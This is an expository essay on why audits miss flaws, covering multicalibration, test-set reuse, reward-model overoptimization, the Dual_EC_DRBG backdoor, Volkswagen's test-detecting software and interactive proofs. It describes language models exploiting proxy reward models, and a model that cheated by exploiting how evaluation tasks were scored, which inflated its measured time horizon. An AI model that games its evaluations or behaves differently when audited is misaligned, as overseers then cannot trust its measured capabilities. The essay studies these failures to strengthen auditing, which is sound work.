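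They ran such algorithms more than 40,000 times, on over 1,000 models and five tabular data sets. Models that were already calibrated for the whole population were usually close to multicalibrated too. On a survey of medical visits, a neural network's worst group error was 0.086, and the best versions of two multicalibration algorithms gave 0.104 and 0.076, neither a significant improvement. Poorly calibrated models did improve, but most of the gain was available without using the groups. For a naive Bayes model, which treats its features as independent, the worst group error started at 0.287. Isotonic regression, an older technique that adjusts scores for the whole population, reduced it to 0.122, and the better of the two multicalibration algorithms reached 0.104.

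The algorithms helped more on images and text. They reduced the worst group error from 0.07 to 0.02 for a network that detects tumours in tissue images, and from 0.09 to 0.05 for a network that rates product reviews. Isotonic regression still did better in some cases. For a model that flags toxic comments, it reduced the error from 0.06 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043.

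These results differ from those of Kearns and colleagues, who found that groups outside the audit fared badly, in part because that study audited false positive rates instead of calibration. A model that predicts the true probabilities is calibrated in every group, so training for accuracy tends to produce calibration in every group. It doesn't tend to equalize false positive rates, because a group with a higher true rate gets more high scores, and therefore more false positives, even from a perfect predictor. One auditor also searched a very large family of combined groups, while the other checked a short list.

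In a more recent study, *MCGrad*, Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) compared the same methods on groups named in the audit and groups that weren't. They started from a logistic regression, a standard simple predictor, on each of 11 data sets and applied several corrections. They then measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, once among fewer than 15 named groups per data set and once among a large collection of groups generated by combining features. The table shows the average reduction in that measure.

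| Method | What it receives | Reduction on named groups | Reduction on unnamed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotonic regression | Scores only | 16% | 9.6% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm (2018) | The named groups | 36% | 1.4% |
| Tree-based algorithm (2025) | The named groups | 51% | 11.9% |
| MCGrad | The features, without a list of groups | 54% | 56.1% |

The original algorithm gave almost no benefit to groups outside its list, as the definition permits, and on 4 of the 11 data sets it made results worse for the worst-off of those groups.

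MCGrad's even performance needs more careful interpretation, partly because most of the team works at Meta, which developed the method. The unnamed groups are also defined by features that MCGrad searches, so they lie inside its test class but outside the other algorithms'. The experiment shows that widening the class protects more groups, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't measure how MCGrad would do on a group defined by something missing from the data. On the survey of medical visits, which both studies used, MCGrad's gain was only 2.8 per cent, in line with what Hansen and colleagues found there.

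### How repeated scoring wears out a test set

Optimization can also defeat an audit whose tests are all correct if the developer runs them repeatedly on the same records. Developers usually score their models on records they have set aside, called a holdout or test set. The machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping these records in a "vault" until the end of the analysis, because reusing them appears to invalidate the statistical guarantee.

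Suppose a test set has 10,000 records whose outcomes are fair coin tosses, so no predictor can be right more than half the time on new records. A developer makes 1,000 random predictors, scores them all on the test set and keeps the best. Its score will be about 51.6 per cent, so even after 1,000 attempts the score overstates accuracy on new records by only about 1.6 percentage points.

A developer who uses all the scores can get a much higher test score by reversing every predictor that scored below 50 per cent and then letting all 1,000 vote on each record. After the reversals, the predictors are right on an average of only 50.4 per cent of the test records, but their small advantages add up, and the majority is right on about 60 per cent. On new records it is still right half the time. With k predictors and n test records, the false gain from voting grows roughly in proportion to √(k/n),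 while the gain from choosing the best predictor grows in proportion to √(log k / n). Voting inflates the score more because the final predictor depends on every earlier score, so it contains information about the test records that no single predictor had.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) proposed a remedy based on differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to each answer that no single record affects it noticeably. The analyst can then learn about the population but hardly anything about individual records in the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) turned this into a procedure called Thresholdout, which compares a model's score on the training data with its score on the holdout. If the two nearly agree, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the holdout; otherwise it returns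 the holdout score with some noise. The guarantee holds no matter how the analyst chooses her next question.

In one case in the paper's experiment, as with the coin tosses, the labels were unrelated to any of the features. When an analyst chose features by consulting an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored far above chance on that holdout. With Thresholdout, the reported score stayed near the true value.

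### Why competitions show so little of it

The 2014 paper also claimed that this kind of overfitting was common in practice, citing evidence from Kaggle, a company that runs prediction competitions. Competitors submit models many times and see their scores on a public leaderboard, but a separate private test set decides the winners. According to the paper, comparing the public and private scores "frequently reveals significant overfitting".

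Roelofs and colleagues checked this claim in 2019 across a large number of Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls the result deeply surprising and adds that the public ranking was a very good guide to the private one. It also cites a 2019 study of ImageNet, an image collection that thousands of papers had used as a benchmark, in which Recht and colleagues tested models on newly collected images. The models kept nearly the same order, but this doesn't show that they kept their scores, because the order would be the same if every model lost ten points.

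The theory and the observations are compatible because the theory covers the worst possible analyst. The voting strategy submits random predictors and collects the noise in their scores. Competitors submit models trained for accuracy, which tend to make the same mistakes, so selecting among them by score exploits much less noise. If two models of equal accuracy differ on 5 per cent of 10,000 records, chance typically separates their scores by about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.7 for two random predictors.

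Even for unrelated models, choosing the best score does limited harm on a large test set. For 1,000 models fixed in advance and scored on 10,000 records, a standard bound gives a 95 per cent chance that every score is within 2.3 points of its true value. Reusing the test set becomes dangerous when each new model depends closely on the earlier scores. Kaggle competitors also have a reason to avoid such dependence, since the private set determines the prize.

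Other explanations concern the format of the contest. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) reviewed six contests and found no substantial overfitting to the competitors' own validation data, despite heavy reuse. It suggests that a drop in score on the public leaderboard warned competitors that they might be overfitting. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* cites a theoretical result that reuse does less harm when a task has many possible answers instead of two.

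The same 2025 paper also reports some degree of this harm in about 40 per cent of the automatic searches for model settings that it studied. In such a search, a program tries many combinations of settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. Splitting the data repeatedly in different ways, instead of relying on one fixed holdout, reduced the harm substantially.

The Kaggle result is also limited because the public and private test sets usually come from the same source, and the contest scores them by the same rule. A model that guesses a diagnosis by recognizing which hospital took the X-ray would do well on both sets and fail at a new hospital. Comparing the two scores detects models that have fitted the noise in one sample, but it can't detect a flaw that raises both scores, which was the danger in the earlier example of a developer who deploys the most profitable model that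 passes.

### Training against a learned judge

Fresh records don't help when the scoring rule is wrong. This is a central problem in training language models. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a separate network, the reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, though the reward model is an imperfect substitute for human judgment.

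Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured the effects of optimizing a language model against a proxy reward model. Asking people to judge every version of the model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model to supply the preferences instead. They trained a smaller proxy on those preferences, optimized the language model against the proxy alone, and recorded how the gold score changed. In the main comparison, they kept the language model at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 points and varied the size of the proxy.

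They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, while reinforcement learning adjusts the language model itself. To compare them, they measured how far the distribution of answers had moved from the original model's, using a standard quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written K. With d = √K, and with the gold score starting at 0, the fitted curves are

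best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

The coefficient α gives the initial gain, and β determines how fast the proxy's errors cancel it. The values of α and β differ between methods.

Both curves rise, reach a peak and fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β), and the gold score returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5. Since K for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more answers than that raises the proxy score but lowers the gold score.

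For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of β × d. Gao and colleagues found that they could keep α the same for all proxy sizes and vary only β, which changed smoothly enough with size to predict the peak for different proxies. Larger proxies have a smaller β, and the peak is very sensitive to β. If β falls by a quarter, from α/3 to α/4, the peak moves from d = 7.4 to d = 20 and roughly doubles in height.

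At large distances, the proxy's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to √K for both methods, so a developer who sees only that score cannot detect the turning point and has no reason to stop.

Random errors in the proxy could not by themselves produce the decline. Suppose the proxy score were the gold score plus an independent error, and the gold score and the error followed bell curves of the same width. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score would then also appear in the gold score, however strict the selection. The best of 1,000 answers would beat the average by about 4.6 on the proxy and 2.3 on the gold model, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Further selection would raise the average gold score by less and less but never lower it. For best-of-n, the gold score can fall only if, among the answers with the highest proxy scores, a higher proxy score goes with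 a lower gold score. The proxy must therefore have specific errors that strong selection finds, much as a test class has specific gaps.

Recent work confirms the shape of the curve and questions what determines it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the 2022 experiment its closest empirical predecessor and describes the same curve, which rises in proportion to √K and then declines. It also notes that in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues found an inverted U in methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. These methods have no separate reward model, so the problem doesn't depend on having one to exploit.

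The 2026 paper also notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but found no explicit law for its effect, and that later research often takes the proxy as given. Researchers have therefore seldom asked how far a language model can safely move based on a given set of preferences. This may be the more useful question for an auditor, because an organization can decide how much preference data to buy before training begins.

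### Failures that no available test detects

In each of these experiments, the researchers could see the failure because they had a second, better test, such as skin-colour labels or a gold reward model. The measured failure rates therefore cover only flaws that the second test can detect. The reward-model experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth by definition. If people prefer confident answers even when those answers are false, a gold model that imitates people will also score them higher, and both the proxy and gold scores will rise as the answers become more misleading.

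Such flaws almost certainly exist in any real predictor. Hansen and colleagues point out that one can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor is miscalibrated, for example by collecting the people for whom it was wrong. Identifying those people in advance may be as hard as making perfect predictions, so an auditor can know that the group exists and still have no test for membership in it.

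One way around this is to generate outcomes from a known formula. Kim and colleagues took real health records of 40,000 people and created an artificial disease, using a different formula for each combination of age group and sex. Neither the predictor nor the auditor received age or sex. For older women, the correction reduced the error from 36.8 to 26.5 per cent. Because a formula produced every outcome, the researchers know that someone with the formula and the full record would make no mistakes. In ordinary health data, the remaining 26.5 per cent could be mistaken for unavoidable chance. But such an experiment covers only the kinds of pattern that its designers thought to include.

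Statistical estimates of undiscovered flaws have a similar gap. Suppose two teams audit a system independently. The first finds 20 flaws, the second finds 15, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so if it also found half of all flaws, there are 30 in total and 5 remain undiscovered. This method, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that either team has a reasonable chance of finding every flaw. If the system had another hundred flaws that neither team's tests could detect, the teams' counts would be unchanged and the estimate would still be 5.

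## Deployed systems that met a test outside the original set

A new use of a system can expose a flaw that no available test detects. This has often happened with random number generators, because scientists use them in calculations that depend on their output in ways the standard tests don't check.

### RANDU's fifteen planes

RANDU is a generator that IBM supplied for its computers in the 1960s. It starts from an odd number and repeatedly multiplies by 65,539, keeping only the remainder after division by 2^31:

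x(k+1) = 65539 × x(k) mod 2^31.

IBM's programmers chose these constants because 32-bit hardware could do the arithmetic quickly. The multiplier equals 2^16 + 3, which leads to a simple relation between any three successive values. Applying the rule twice multiplies x(k) by

(2^16 + 3)² = 2^32 + 6 × 2^16 + 9.

The term 2^32 is a multiple of 2^31, so it disappears from the remainder. The rest equals 6 × (2^16 + 3) − 9, and (2^16 + 3) × x(k) is x(k+1). Therefore

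x(k+2) = 6x(k+1) − 9x(k) mod 2^31.

Starting from 1, for example, the second value is 65,539 and the third is 6 × 65,539 − 9 = 393,225.

Programs usually divide each value by 2^31 to get a number u between 0 and 1. The relation then makes u(k+2) − 6u(k+1) + 9u(k) a whole number. Since each u is strictly between 0 and 1, this number is strictly between −6 and 10, so it can only be one of the 15 values from −5 to 9. Each value defines a plane, so if a program uses three successive outputs as the coordinates of a point in a cube, every point falls on one of 15 parallel planes.

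RANDU's flaw does not show up in single values. The generator runs through 2^29 different values before it repeats, and they are spread evenly over the range, so a histogram looks flat. Successive pairs also fill a square reasonably well. But a test that checks whether u(k+2) − 6u(k+1) + 9u(k) is a whole number always returns yes on RANDU's output, and returns yes on random 31-bit values only about once in two billion tries.

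The planes are about 0.092 apart, so a ball with a diameter of 0.09 fits between two of them. A program that estimates the ball's volume by counting random points inside it should get about 380 hits from a million points, but with RANDU it gets none, however long it runs.

A researcher noticed the problem as early as 1963, but RANDU remained in wide use into the 1970s, and some Fortran compilers still included it in 1999. In 1968 George Marsaglia proved that every generator of this type puts its triples on a limited number of planes. With RANDU's modulus, a better multiplier could have put them on as many as 2,344 planes.

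### A generator with known defects gives the right answer

By 1990, programmers had newer generators that avoided Marsaglia's planes and did much better on statistical tests. In *Good Generators Give Wrong Answers*, James (1993) recalls that experts considered them better in every way. In *Monte Carlo simulations*, Ferrenberg, Landau and Wong (1992) then used several generators in a physics calculation and found that some of the new ones gave wrong results.

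One test outside the original set was a simulation of the Ising model, a simplified magnet in which each atom on a grid has a spin that points up or down and tends to align with its neighbours. For a grid of 16 by 16 atoms, physicists can calculate the exact average energy and the exact specific heat, which measures how much the energy fluctuates. An accurate simulation must reproduce both values.

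Murdoch (1993), in *Re: Nonrandom Random Numbers?*, summarized the results for an internet newsgroup. The researchers tested five generators in 5 to 10 runs of ten million updates each. With the Wolff algorithm, which flips whole clusters of aligned spins, four of the five missed at least one of the exact values by 3 to 100 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average). Only CONG, which belongs to the same old family as RANDU, was accurate. With the Metropolis algorithm, which updates one spin at a time, CONG was off by more than 13 standard errors, while R250, one of the worst with the Wolff algorithm, did well.

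In *Analysis of Random Number Generators Using Monte Carlo Simulation*, Coddington (1993) repeated the experiment with 25 runs for each generator and also found that the result depends on the combination of generator and algorithm. The table shows how many standard errors the specific heat was from the exact value. Coddington counted anything above 3.3 as a failure, since chance would produce it less than one time in a thousand. The Swendsen–Wang algorithm also works with clusters.

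| Generator | Swendsen–Wang | Wolff | Metropolis |
|---|---|---|---|
| R250 | 2.3 | 70.1 | 0.2 |
| CONG | 2.9 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| RCARRY | 7.9 | 15.3 | 5.3 |
| RANECU | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

R250 and RCARRY failed in runs a tenth as long as those with CONG, and the runs with RANECU were longer still. A review by James had recommended RCARRY.

Sources differ on the absolute size of the errors. Murdoch puts the 1992 biases at around 1 part in 10,000, and Schmid and Wilding (1995), in *Errors in Monte Carlo simulations using shift register random number generators*, put them at up to 0.05 per cent. Both figures look too low for the specific heat. In *Cluster Monte Carlo*, Shchur and Blöte measured how the errors shrink in longer versions of the same kind of generator. Their results imply errors for R250 of about 0.14 per cent in the energy and nearly 4 per cent in the specific heat on the worst grid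 size. By any of these estimates, chance variation would have hidden the error in the energy from a physicist running a short simulation.

### Why the simulation was the stronger test

R250 sets each bit to 1 if exactly one of two earlier bits, 103 and 250 places back, is 1, and to 0 otherwise. The three bits therefore always contain an even number of 1s, so a parity test on them has an advantage of 1/2, as with the linear generators in the proofs. In *Hidden Errors in Simulations and the Quality of Pseudorandom Numbers*, Vattulainen, Kankaala and colleagues tested R250 for correlations between the bits of consecutive numbers and found no fault when the starting values were good. These tests cover only nearby numbers, so they miss a relation that reaches back 250 places.

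Schmid and Wilding measured the relation directly by multiplying each output by the two that produced it. Three independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average product of 1/8, or 0.125, but R250 gave 0.107. The rule for combining bits accounts for the whole difference. Under this rule, the three numbers never all have a 1 in the same binary position, whereas independent numbers would do so 1/8 of the time. Three 1s contribute 1/8 to the product in the first position, 1/64 in the second, and so on, so the average falls by 1/8 × (1/8 + 1/64 + …) = 1/56, to 0.107. Schmid and Wilding found the same value for every other pair of lags they tried, so using numbers from further back doesn't remove the flaw.

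Mertens and Bauke (2004), in *Entropy of pseudo-random-number generators*, explain how the Wolff algorithm exposes the flaw in R250. The program uses random numbers to accept or reject each candidate for a cluster, and the cluster stops growing only when no candidates remain. The last numbers used for a cluster therefore produce more rejections than usual, even with a perfect generator. R250 then uses those numbers to compute later ones. If a leading bit of 1 means rejection, 60 per cent of the leading bits near the end of a cluster might be 1. Combining two such bits gives a 1 when they differ, which happens with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48, so the program accepts too many candidates and the next cluster grows too large.

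This explanation fits the finding by Shchur and Blöte that the error is largest when the average cluster contains about as many atoms as the generator's longest lag. For R250, that happens on a 22 by 22 grid. They also found a check that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Replacing every random number u by 1 − u should make no difference, but with these generators it reverses the sign of the error, so two runs are enough to reveal a bias.

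After 1992, researchers concluded that the random number generator R250 was safe with the Metropolis algorithm. Schmid and Wilding then used the two together on a different magnet model with 500 atoms, and found a 20 per cent asymmetry between two states that should have been equally likely. Each pass over the grid used 1,000 random numbers, a multiple of 250, so each atom received numbers from the same position in the generator's cycle every time. The asymmetry disappeared when they discarded one extra number after each pass. They concluded that "every new application is also a new pseudo random number test".

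Coddington's best group included generators of CONG's type with a modulus of 2^48. A later project used a generator with that modulus to simulate a three-dimensional magnet. On grids whose side was a multiple of 64, the generator produced errors that reached 21 per cent for one quantity. The project's paper, *Dynamic critical behavior of the Swendsen--Wang Algorithm for the three-dimensional Ising model*, reports that the team discarded about nine and a half years of computer time.

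### A standard with a possible hidden key

These generators unintentionally failed in physics simulations, but whoever chose the constants for Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept the only practical way to break it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this generator and three others in a 2006 cryptography standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence, had promoted this generator. It uses points on an elliptic curve, which can be added together by a fixed rule. Multiplying a point P by a number s means adding s copies of P together. This is fast even for enormous s, but nobody has published a practical way to recover s from P and sP on a large, well-chosen curve.

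The standard fixes two points, P and Q. In slightly simplified form, the generator with secret state s does the following.

1. It computes the point sQ, drops the first 16 of the 256 bits of its horizontal coordinate, and outputs the other 240.
2. It computes sP and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next state.

Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e for which P = eQ. Such a person can take one output and try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing bits. About half give a point on the curve, and one of these is R = sQ. Multiplying it by e gives

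eR = e × sQ = s × eQ = sP,

which reveals the next state. The following output shows which guess was right, and from then on the person can predict everything the generator produces. Choosing e first and calculating P from it is easy, while finding e from the published points is infeasible as far as anyone knows. A test that uses e has an advantage of almost 1, but an auditor who studies only the code and its output can't run it.

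The generator also had a smaller flaw that anyone could find. Schoenmakers and Sidorenko showed in 2006 that an ordinary PC could distinguish its output from random bits, because the generator discards too few bits. Each 240-bit string has 65,536 possible completions, and about 32,768 of them, typically plus or minus 128, give a point on the curve. Strings with more valid completions come up more often. Testing whether a single string has more than the average number gives an advantage of only about 0.0016, but over a million outputs the total number of valid completions is about four standard deviations higher than expected for random bits.

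Shumow and Ferguson, who worked at Microsoft, described the possible hidden key at a cryptography conference in 2007. They did not claim that anyone held it. NIST nevertheless kept the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, in the standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC_DRBG, dropped it from a draft in 2014 and published the revised standard without it in 2015. In December 2013, Reuters reported that the security company RSA had received $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened the product.

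Nobody has published e, so the public record doesn't prove that the NSA has it. But an incident at Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, shows that the danger was practical. Juniper used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q. *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* (Checkoway et al., 2016) found that someone replaced that value in the company's firewall software in 2012. Anyone who knew the matching e could then decrypt traffic passing through the affected firewalls. Juniper disclosed the unauthorized code only in December 2015.

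The designers could have ruled out a hidden key by computing the points from a published string with a public scrambling function, so that nobody could have chosen e first. Others could then have easily checked how the designers chose the points, instead of having to test the output for a hidden key, which is impossible.

### A car that passed in the laboratory

Volkswagen's diesel cars were able to pass their US emissions test because the test was predictable. Regulators measured nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and contribute to smog, while a car on rollers followed a published schedule of speeds.

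In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on real roads. The team put portable instruments in the cars, drove them in several Californian cities, and drove one from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson and colleagues, 2014) gives the results in grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

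| Car | Legal limit | Laboratory | Road routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.043 | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.5 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.67 |

Both cars easily met the limit in the laboratory, but the Jetta exceeded it by a factor of about 14 to 35 on the road. A BMW in the same study generally stayed near or below the limit, so diesel technology could not explain the difference.

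Volkswagen blamed technical problems for its cars' high emissions and, in December 2014, recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulator tested updated cars and still found high emissions. When regulators refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software detected the laboratory test. *How They Did It* (Contag et al., 2017) shows that the code compared the distance travelled since the engine started with the known test schedules. If the trip matched none of them, the car reduced its emission controls. In its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that employees had used the recall to make the detection more precise by checking whether the steering wheel turned.

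The software was a distinguisher between audits and ordinary driving. If a car runs its emission controls fully only when its software classifies a drive as an audit, the software's advantage is the share of audits with full controls minus the share of ordinary trips with full controls. An auditor can therefore limit this kind of cheating by making audits resemble ordinary use. If no software in the car can distinguish the two with an advantage above 0.05, a car that runs clean in 90 per cent of audits must run clean on at least 85 per cent of ordinary trips.

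The European Union began requiring road tests for new types of car in 2017, at first allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The test rules restrict temperature, altitude and the mix of roads, so a manufacturer could still cut emission controls outside those conditions.

High emissions on the road don't by themselves prove intent. *Real-World Exhaust Emissions from Modern Diesel Cars* (Franco et al., 2014) found that 15 diesel cars from several manufacturers emitted, on average, about seven times the European limit on the road. Tuning an engine for the official test schedule can produce such a gap without any software that detects the test. Road measurements revealed Volkswagen's failure, but regulators needed an admission, and later the code, to establish that it was deliberate.

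### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. As the law specifies, the auditor calculates each group's impact ratio by dividing the share of its applicants that the tool selects by the share in the group with the highest selection rate. If the tool selects 40 per cent of men and 32 per cent of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8.

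The 23 groups are two sexes, seven categories of race or ethnicity, and their 14 combinations. Checking the combinations would catch the gerrymandered classifier that Kearns and colleagues described if its two attributes were sex and race. The law doesn't require the same calculation for age or disability, so a tool that rejects every applicant over 50 can have perfect ratios.

In the terms used for predictors, the class contains one test, "the tool selected this person", which the auditor applies to pairs of groups. The test's advantage is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. A ratio is stricter than the advantage when rates are small. Rates of 40 and 32 per cent give a ratio of 0.8 and an advantage of 0.08, while rates of 2 and 1.6 per cent give the same ratio but an advantage of only 0.004. With 1,000 applicants in each group, the lower rates mean that the tool selected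 20 people from one group and 16 from the other, a difference that chance could easily produce.

These tests don't use information about who would have done the job well. A lottery has ratios close to 1, and so does a tool that picks the best men and a random selection of women at the same rate. Unlike multiaccuracy, the law checks for parity between groups and sets no tolerance. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with Local Law 144, although it may be liable under other discrimination laws.

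For tools that give scores instead of selecting people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1. But if the top 100 scores all belong to men, an employer that interviews the top 100 will interview no women. Pooling records from several employers can also hide a disparity, since one that favours men and another that favours women can cancel out.

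Enforcement has been a bigger problem than the choice of tests. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices the law requires for applicants. The study doesn't count the remaining employers as violators, because the law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider cannot tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that has no such tool. *Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, reports that unclear definitions and poor access to data also made the audits hard to carry out.

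The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, and it had received two in two years. The low number is unsurprising, since rejected applicants rarely know that an employer used such a tool, let alone how it treated everyone else.

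### A capability claim depends on its evaluator

Developers of language models also publish results from tests they know in advance. Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023), in *Pseudointelligence*, apply the definition of pseudorandomness to such results. They describe a capability as a distribution μ over questions and acceptable answers. An evaluator e asks questions, may choose each one in light of earlier answers, and finally accepts or rejects. A model g passes with tolerance ε if

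|Pr[e accepts g] − Pr[e accepts μ]| ≤ ε.

The proposal concerns the ability to learn, so it applies the inequality to a training method as well as to a finished model. The training method produces a model from examples of a capability, and a second method produces an evaluator for that capability from separate examples. The training method is pseudointelligent, relative to a class of evaluators and a set of capabilities, if its models pass with high probability for every capability in the set.

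A fixed benchmark is a simple evaluator in this framework. It picks a stored question and accepts an answer that matches the stored one. When every question has a single correct answer, a model that memorized the benchmark passes perfectly. When a question has two equally good answers, an expert matches the stored one only half the time, while the model always matches it. An ordinary leaderboard would rank the model first for its higher acceptance rate, but under the inequality that excess distinguishes the model from the expert with an advantage of 0.5.

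Murty and colleagues conclude from the definition that anyone who claims a capability should name the evaluator, and that developers who spend more on models should also spend more on evaluation. They reject evidence from a model that evaluates itself, because a model that compares its answers with its own will accept all of them, however many are wrong. They don't prove how strong an evaluator must be for a given model, and they acknowledge that real use may fall outside any stated class.

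The rule for scoring answers is also part of the evaluator. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, in hours of skilled human work. Its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, gives a horizon of 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated by exploiting the way a task was set up or scored.

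A modest amount of cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In an invented example, a model honestly completes 45 per cent of 16-hour tasks, cheats on 20 per cent and fails the other 35. Under any scoring rule, its odds of success fall by a fifth whenever the task length doubles. Counting the cheating as failure gives odds of 45 to 55 and a horizon of about 9 hours. Leaving those attempts out gives odds of 45 to 35 and a horizon of about 35 hours, and counting them as successes gives 65 to 35 and about 110 hours. Success declines so slowly with task length that a small change in the odds moves the horizon a long way.

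METR doesn't regard its June figures as robust, and it had warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Two of the three figures are above that limit. The lowest, 11.3 hours, is more informative about honest work, but it depends on how well the evaluators recognized cheating. Any cheating they missed counts as a success under all three rules, so even the lowest figure could be too high.

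## Proofs and experiments in which a weaker auditor questions a stronger party

The audits described so far mostly compare a system's output with samples from reality, but an auditor can also question the party that makes a claim. Complexity theorists study such exchanges as interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover whose power may be unlimited. The verifier must accept a true claim with high probability when the prover follows the protocol, and must reject a false claim with high probability whatever the prover does.

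The questions have to be random. *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* (Goldreich, 2019) explains that a prover can predict every question from a verifier that uses no randomness, so the prover could send all its answers at once as a written proof. A verifier that uses randomness can probably check far more. In polynomial time, it can check the answer to any yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

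In an early example by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, a prover claims that two networks are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are different, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they are the same network with different labels, the shuffled copy contains no information about the verifier's choice, so even a prover with unlimited computing power is right only half the time. Its chance of answering 20 such questions correctly is below one in a million.

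### Checking a product without recomputing it

Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a check of this kind for matrix multiplication in the 1970s. Suppose a company multiplies two n-by-n matrices, A and B, and reports C as the product. The schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications, or a billion for n = 1,000. An auditor can check C as follows.

1. After receiving C, toss a coin for each of n positions to get a vector r of 0s and 1s.
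2. Multiply B by r, then A by the result, which gives A(Br). Separately, compute Cr.
3. Reject C if A(Br) and Cr differ.

Each of the three multiplications by a vector takes about n² steps, so a round takes about 3 million steps for n = 1,000. Twenty rounds take 60 million, or 6 per cent of the work of recomputing the product.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the company reports 51 instead of 50. With r = (1, 0), both A(Br) and Cr are (19, 43), so the auditor misses the error. With r = (0, 1), A(Br) is (22, 50) but Cr is (22, 51), so the auditor catches it.

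Each round misses an error with probability at most 1/2. If C is not equal to AB, then D = C − AB has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. With the other entries of r fixed, changing its j-th entry from 0 to 1 changes the i-th entry of Dr by a nonzero amount, so at most one of the two choices makes that entry of Dr 0. Twenty independent rounds therefore miss a false product with probability at most 2^−20, less than one in a million.

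This bound holds for every false C, however much computing power the company used to choose it. Many false products pass the test for any single r, but each fails at least half of the 2^n possible tests. This distinguishes them from the predictors that passed every test in a class but failed a simple test outside it.

The company must fix C before it learns r. If it knew the 20 vectors in advance and n were larger than 20, it could always find a nonzero row whose product with each vector is 0. It could then add that row to any row of the true product to get a false product that passes all 20 rounds.

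But the auditor doesn't need n independent coin tosses per round. Suppose the matrices contain whole numbers. Dividing a nonzero row of D by the largest power of 2 that divides all its entries leaves at least one odd entry. If r has an odd number of 1s at the positions of the odd entries, the divided row times r is odd, so it can't be 0. The vector r therefore only has to look random to parity tests, which the small-bias generators described earlier achieve. For a million columns, about 80 random bits per round are enough, and they raise the chance of missing an error by less than one in a million compared with independent tosses. This works even against a company that has unlimited computing power and knows the generator, provided it fixes C before the auditor draws the 80 bits.

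### Checking a learned model with less data than learning it

A matrix product has an exact definition, but a client who buys a predictive model usually wants to know something vaguer, namely whether the model is about as good as any of its kind. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, made this claim precise and asked when checking it takes less data than learning the model. The company proposes a model h from a stated class, and the client should accept it only if

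error of h ≤ lowest error of any model in the class + ε.

The client can draw a few records from the population, and the protocol has to work against a company with unlimited computing power.

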